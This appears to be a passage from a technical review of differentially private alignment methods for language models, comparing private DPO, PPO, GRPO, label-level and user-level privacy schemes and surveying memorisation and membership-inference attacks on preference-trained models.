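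The second test uses Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the private reward model picked the reply people preferred 58.9% of the time at an epsilon of 0.5 and 59.7% at an epsilon of 2. DP-DPO and DP-RLHF scored between 52% and 53%.

These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. Cho and Sun count how often the preferred reply gets the higher reward from the reward model, and how often it gets the higher total probability from the policies. Total probability tends to favour short replies, and DPO doesn't train for it. DPO instead raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the reference model, which the test leaves out. There is also no reward model trained without privacy, so the comparison can't show how much privacy reduced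 performance. The scores barely change with epsilon, which Cho and Sun take as a sign that the frozen features are limiting performance.

The clipping argument may not hold here either. The experiment set the clipping bound to 1, which leaves all gradients intact only if every representation has length 0.5 or less. With 2,048 entries per representation, the entries would have to be around 0.01 in size, and the listed settings don't include rescaling them to that size.

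A better reward model doesn't necessarily produce better answers, and Cho and Sun show the whole procedure on only one prompt, a request for a chief executive's phone number. It returned an invented number with 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal with 8 or more. With $N$ candidates, the method can only choose among answers the public model already gives, and it makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely. It also multiplies the compute needed to generate each reply by $N$ for as long as the product runs. A developer with public prompts could instead do the extra computation once, by running ordinary PPO against the private reward model.

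### DPO against PPO on a larger model

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, compare private DPO and private PPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They use a private version of AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. A public reward model scored answers to 300 test prompts:

| Method | Epsilon 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | No privacy |
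|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| PPO | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.84 |

DPO scores higher than PPO almost everywhere, and privacy does not seem to lower the reward at an epsilon of 3 or more, but there are good reasons not to rely on either result. Private training at an epsilon of 3 beats non-private training for both methods, and the reward falls when epsilon rises from 0 to 1. At an epsilon of 0 the data can have no influence, yet the scores for Llama range from 1.49 to 1.60 depending on the optimizer and method. That spread is three times DPO's lead at an epsilon of 3. On a third model, DeepSeek-7B, DPO beats PPO by either 0.0250 or 0.0254 in all 24 comparisons, and separate training runs would not normally produce such regular differences. Some scores in the paper's text also differ from those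 in its tables.

The privacy guarantee is unclear. In their analysis, Chen and colleagues say they sample without replacement, so they forgo amplification by subsampling and add up the privacy losses over three epochs. But in their experimental settings, they say they used the moments accountant, which relies on that amplification. The two methods require very different amounts of noise. Their pseudocode also clips the gradient of the whole batch once instead of clipping each record's gradient, which would lose the benefit of large batches.

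Chen and colleagues report gains of up to about 15% over DP-SGD and present them as gains over Wu and colleagues, who actually used AdamW on clipped, noisy gradients. The comparison shows at most that AdamW beats plain gradient steps. Whether DPO or PPO performs better under noise remains open, especially since DP-DPO did slightly worse than DP-RLHF on Gemma.

### Private reinforcement learning on a newer model

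Zhao and colleagues made the most careful measurements, in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with their private version of GRPO at an epsilon of 8, on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA). The reward came from an answer checker instead of human feedback, so only the noisy policy update carries over to DPPPO.

| Task | Accuracy before | After private training | Non-private gain (points) | Share of gain kept |
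|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 51.6% | 2.96 | 85% |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 74.3% | 4.02 | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 71.5% | 10.52 | 45% |

Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that Wu and colleagues did not. They repeated the private training, including the noise, but set every advantage to zero, so correct answers earned no credit. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original model on both mathematical tasks, which means the gains came from the reward.

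Some of the model's gain on MATH came from learning to format its answers. The checker accepts only boxed answers, and counting unboxed answers as well reduced the gain from 2.5 points to 1.3. The remaining gain came entirely from the 668 of 4,499 problems on which the original model had left its answer unboxed.

An epsilon of 8 guarantees little privacy, so the MATH runs with the noise level for an epsilon of 1 matter more. They scored only 0.57 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.19 points lower to 0.06 higher. On the Reddit summaries, by contrast, an epsilon of 1 made every model worse. The tasks and models differ too much to say why the results differ.

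Zhao and colleagues suggest that privacy hurts performance more when a task leaves more to learn. On the mathematical tasks, the noise is eight to nine times as long as the largest possible clipped signal, which shortens each useful step. Short steps are enough for a gain of three points but not for one of ten. The experiments don't separate this explanation from others, and the film reviews fit it poorly, since GPT-2 improved a great deal on that task and kept most of the gain with privacy. However, GPT-2 had about 4,900 updates, while the Qwen model had 50 or 100.

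The 85% and 90% figures are also rough, because the non-private runs used different settings and a single seed. Only the CommonsenseQA runs used the same settings with and without privacy, and there the private model scored 5.8 points lower. Zhao and colleagues did not run a membership attack on the private models. They also note that a stronger model might gain more from the reward, and nobody has yet tested whether it would lose more to the noise.

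## Protecting the users who give the feedback

Private training lowers model quality, so it matters how much ordinary training leaks. Several groups have attacked models trained on preferences without privacy protection. Their results depend heavily on how the data reached the model.

### What ordinary preference training leaks

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, studied coding assistants, which can learn from the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. They generated 6,554 Python programs and put invented file paths containing people's names into 1,489 of them. After training the model, they gave it the start of a program and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a close match as memorised only if a control model that had never seen the program failed to produce one.

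| How the data entered training | Lines of code memorised | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2% | 0.6% |

A reward model gives the language model only a score for each answer, so little of the reward model's training text can reach the language model. The direct method was identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO. Pappu and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2B and the other two methods on Gemini Nano-1, so differences in the table may come from the model as well as the method.

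Reinforcement learning doesn't fully erase what a model memorised earlier. In a separate run, 43% to 47% of the lines memorised during SFT were still memorised afterwards. The drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model, also helps preserve what that model memorised. The SFT model reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, this rate was unchanged with a strong penalty but fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

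The model memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts it saw only during reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes. But such prompts can leak. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) took a model trained with PPO on public mathematics problems and prompted it with only the opening of its chat format. The model produced questions, some of which matched the training set word for word. During PPO, the probability of some training questions rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. PPO doesn't directly train a model to produce its prompts, and Barbero and colleagues could not explain the rise. Their attack needs control over the chat format, which closed services normally don't allow.

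A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing the text. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an attacker who has a prompt, both answers and a copy of the model from before preference training. The attacker checks how much training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Mistral-7B trained on Stack Exchange answers, the attack scored 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against PPO. On film reviews, it scored 0.56 against DPO and 0.51 against PPO.

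These results favour PPO, but the attack relies on the same probability ratios that DPO adjusts, so it may be poorly suited to PPO. The attack also targets only the policy. A company may keep using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that each pick leaks a little about the comparisons, with no limit on the total over many queries. A private reward model avoids this.

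None of these attacks is designed to reveal which answer a person preferred. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could infer this on three datasets. Ordinary DPO improved the attacker's guesses by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on unseen pairs. The comparison with unseen pairs matters because a well-trained model predicts many people's preferences correctly without having seen them.

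### The preference or the whole record

Jiang and colleagues protect only the preference. Their guarantee, a form of label DP, compares two datasets that have the same text but differ in one person's choice. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also treats prompts and answers as public. In the Reddit summarisation data, for example, the prompt is a public post and a language model wrote both summaries, so the annotator's choice is the only new information. That choice can still be sensitive, because an annotator who compares answers to a political question may reveal a political view, and an investment adviser who rates recommendations may reveal a strategy.

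Cho and Sun object that label DP protects annotators but not a product's users, who write the prompts themselves. In their example of the engineer with Parkinson's disease, the prompt contains the diagnosis and the answer repeats it along with the engineer's approximate age, so hiding which of two answers the engineer preferred would protect almost nothing.

Jiang and colleagues concede that their guarantee is insufficient when the text is sensitive, so the disagreement is mostly about which data a developer has. Label DP suits a company that pays people to compare answers to public prompts. A chat service or the design app in Wu and colleagues' slides needs to protect the whole record. An epsilon for labels isn't comparable to an epsilon for whole records, because a label epsilon of 1 doesn't limit what the model can reveal about the prompt.

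### Hiding the preference

The simplest method is randomized response, which is also used in coin-flip surveys. It keeps each label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and flips it otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it keeps about 73% of labels. Anything computed from the noisy labels is post-processing, so a developer can train on them repeatedly without further privacy loss.

Flipping makes preferences look weaker than they are. If 90% of people prefer one answer, only 68% of the noisy labels do at an epsilon of 1. A developer can correct for this because the flipping probability is known, but the noise still makes the data less informative. Yulian Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, a different group from the one that designed DPPPO, show that in their error bound $n$ noisy labels are worth about

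$$n\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

clean ones. They trained a reward model on noisy labels and used it to align a 1-billion-weight Llama model with PPO:

| Epsilon | Labels kept | Worth in clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.25% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | not tested |
| 2 | 88% | 58% | 60.7% |

The SFT model had a win rate of 53.8%. The gain at an epsilon of 0.5 was only 1.6 points, which could be chance with a test set of 2,313 examples. Non-private DPO reached 70.4%, but the paper reports no non-private run of its own method, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap to DPO comes from privacy.

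Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adds the noise inside DPO instead. Write $v$ for the gradient of $\log\pi(y_b\mid x)-\log\pi(y_{1-b}\mid x)$, the direction that makes the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one. The DPO gradient for one record is $-\beta\psi v$, where $\psi$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. If the person had chosen the other answer, the gradient would be $-\beta(\psi-1)v$. The preference therefore affects only one number, and the noise can go there instead of into billions of weights. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with

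$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+c & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2mm] \psi-1-c & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c=\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Reversing the preference swaps the two probabilities but leaves the two possible gradients unchanged, so seeing the gradient can shift an observer's odds on which response the user preferred by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At the start of training, $\psi$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\tilde\psi$ is then 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. Most updates are about twice as large as normal, and about a quarter go in the wrong direction.

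The code multiplies each record's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each record, so it works with standard software that splits a large model across several processors. It also doesn't rely on amplification by subsampling, so shuffling the data is safe. SFT on preferred answers alone would reveal the preferences before DPO began, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tune on both answers equally.

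They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations at an epsilon of 0.5. The table shows how often training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, on held-out pairs:

| Qwen2.5 model size | Randomized response | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

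On the 3-billion model, non-private DPO scored 64.8% and PrivDPO scored 63.6% at an epsilon of 1. The larger models have no non-private score for comparison, so their results show that the method runs at that scale but not how much privacy affected their scores. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from three small models at an epsilon of 0.5, it preferred PrivDPO to ordinary DPO 40% to 49% of the time. The attacker's extra advantage on training pairs fell below 1 point.

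The comparison with randomized response overstates PrivDPO's advantage, because the baseline trained on flipped labels without correcting for them. Zhang and colleagues use a corrected loss for randomized response, and applying it to DPO gives the same update as PrivDPO, apart from a constant factor. The gains in the table therefore come from the correction, and a developer could get them by randomizing each label once and adding $c$ to $\psi$ for the noisy label. This would also give stronger privacy over several epochs. PrivDPO draws new noise every time it uses a record, so two passes at an epsilon of 0.5 give a total epsilon of 1, while labels randomized once stay at 0.5.

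Jiang and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, which reached only 55% on the 3-billion-parameter model at an epsilon of 16. DP-SGD protects the whole record, which is harder. They list a batch size of 64 for all their experiments, which is very small for DP-SGD.

### When one person gives many records

Most of these guarantees cover a single record or label, but a regular user may contribute dozens. Suppose epsilon is 4 per record and a user has ten records. Changing the records one at a time can multiply an output's probability by up to $e^4$ at each step, so the user's epsilon is 40. The same argument multiplies delta by more than $10^{15}$, so a starting delta of $10^{-5}$ leaves no guarantee. The Gaussian formula from the analysis of DPPPO can instead keep delta at $10^{-5}$. Ten records can shift the gradient sum ten times as far as one, and the formula then gives an epsilon of about 80.

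Randomized response can protect a whole user by dividing the privacy budget among their labels, but the labels quickly become useless as their number grows. With 50 labels and a user-level epsilon of 8, each label gets an epsilon of 0.16, and the method leaves it unchanged with a probability of only 54%. Zhang and colleagues' summarisation experiment has 1,800 users with 50 labels each. By Yulian Wu and colleagues' formula, those 90,000 noisy labels would be worth about 570 clean ones. Using only four labels from each user would give each label an epsilon of 2, and the resulting 7,200 noisy labels would be worth about 4,200 clean ones.

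Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, uses all the labels. It trains the reward model in steps like this:

1. Draw a random batch of users and average the gradients of each user's labels.
2. Check, with some noise, that most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, stop training.
3. Drop users whose average is close to fewer than half of the others. Keep those close to at least two thirds, and keep the rest with a probability in between.
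4. Average the remaining users' gradients, add Gaussian noise and update the weights.

The usual user-level version of DP-SGD clips each user's average gradient and scales the noise to the clipping bound. AUP-RLHF instead scales the noise to how far apart the users' averages should be. Averaging 50 labels reduces random variation by a factor of about seven, so users with similar tastes have similar averages, and less noise is needed. With 50 labels per user at an epsilon of 3, the noise was 0.46 for AUP-RLHF and 1.18 for the usual method.

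With AUP-RLHF at an epsilon of 3, GPT-4 preferred the aligned Gemma-2-2B model's summaries to those of its SFT starting point only 39% of the time. Every other private method also stayed below 50%. AUP-RLHF reached 63% at an epsilon of 8, but the formal privacy guarantee is very weak at that setting. The privacy proof also assumes an epsilon below 1, so it doesn't directly cover either experiment.

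In the experiments, every user contributed the same number of labels. Real services have a few very active users and many who give feedback once, so a developer would have to cap or weight each user's contributions. The guarantee also covers only the labels, so it would not protect a user whose prompts contain a diagnosis.

### Feedback that keeps arriving

A deployed service collects feedback continuously and retrains its models. If a developer trains on the same records every month at an epsilon of 4, the Gaussian formula gives a total epsilon of about 18 after a year. Using only new records each month keeps epsilon at 4 for each record, but the total for someone who contributes every month is still about 18. A company that says it trains on feedback with differential privacy therefore needs to state whether its epsilon applies to a label, a record or a user, and to one training run or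 a whole year.

Yulian Wu and colleagues analyse a system that learns from every new comparison. For each prompt, it generates one answer with its current best policy and another with a policy that favours answers whose reward is still uncertain. The user picks one, and randomized response adds noise to the choice before the system receives it. The system can reuse that noisy label in all later updates without further privacy loss, but each new label a user provides adds to that user's total privacy loss.

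The bound on the quality lost while the system learns grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Privacy multiplies this bound by about 4.7 at an epsilon of 1 and by about 400 at an epsilon of 0.1. The algorithm needs too much computation for practical use, so the experiments cover only the version that learns from a fixed dataset.

If the flipping happens on the user's own device, the company never sees the true preference. DP-SGD, PrivDPO and AUP-RLHF all start from raw labels on the company's servers. But even flipping on the device doesn't hide the conversation, because the company needs the prompt to generate the answers.

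Synthetic data can avoid repeated privacy loss. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, convert each private comparison into the difference between the numerical representations of its two answers. They privately reduce the number of dimensions, group comparisons that reflect similar preferences, and train a small reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD. A language model then writes several answers to each public prompt. One of the reward models, chosen at random with probability proportional to cluster size, selects the best and worst answers to form a new comparison.

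The guarantee covers the private prompts as well as the preferences, and developers can train any number of models on the synthetic comparisons without using more of the privacy budget. Feedback collected later would need a new private run. At an epsilon of 2, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on the synthetic data with DPO had a win rate of 56.5% on HH-RLHF, compared with 37.0% for fine-tuning on real data. Some of that gain may come from the language model that wrote the new answers. Public prompts may also miss subjects that people raise only in private, which would probably matter most for a service for patients.

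Unusual preferences are harder to protect, because a method that limits one person's influence on the model also limits a small group's. Suppose 2% of users rely on screen readers and prefer answers without tables. If their gradients are far enough from everyone else's, AUP-RLHF will treat these users as outliers and drop them. Zhang and colleagues report only average rewards and win rates, which would barely change if answers got worse for 2% of users. Gao and Yang's clustering method could give such a group its own reward model, but it discards clusters with too few comparisons.
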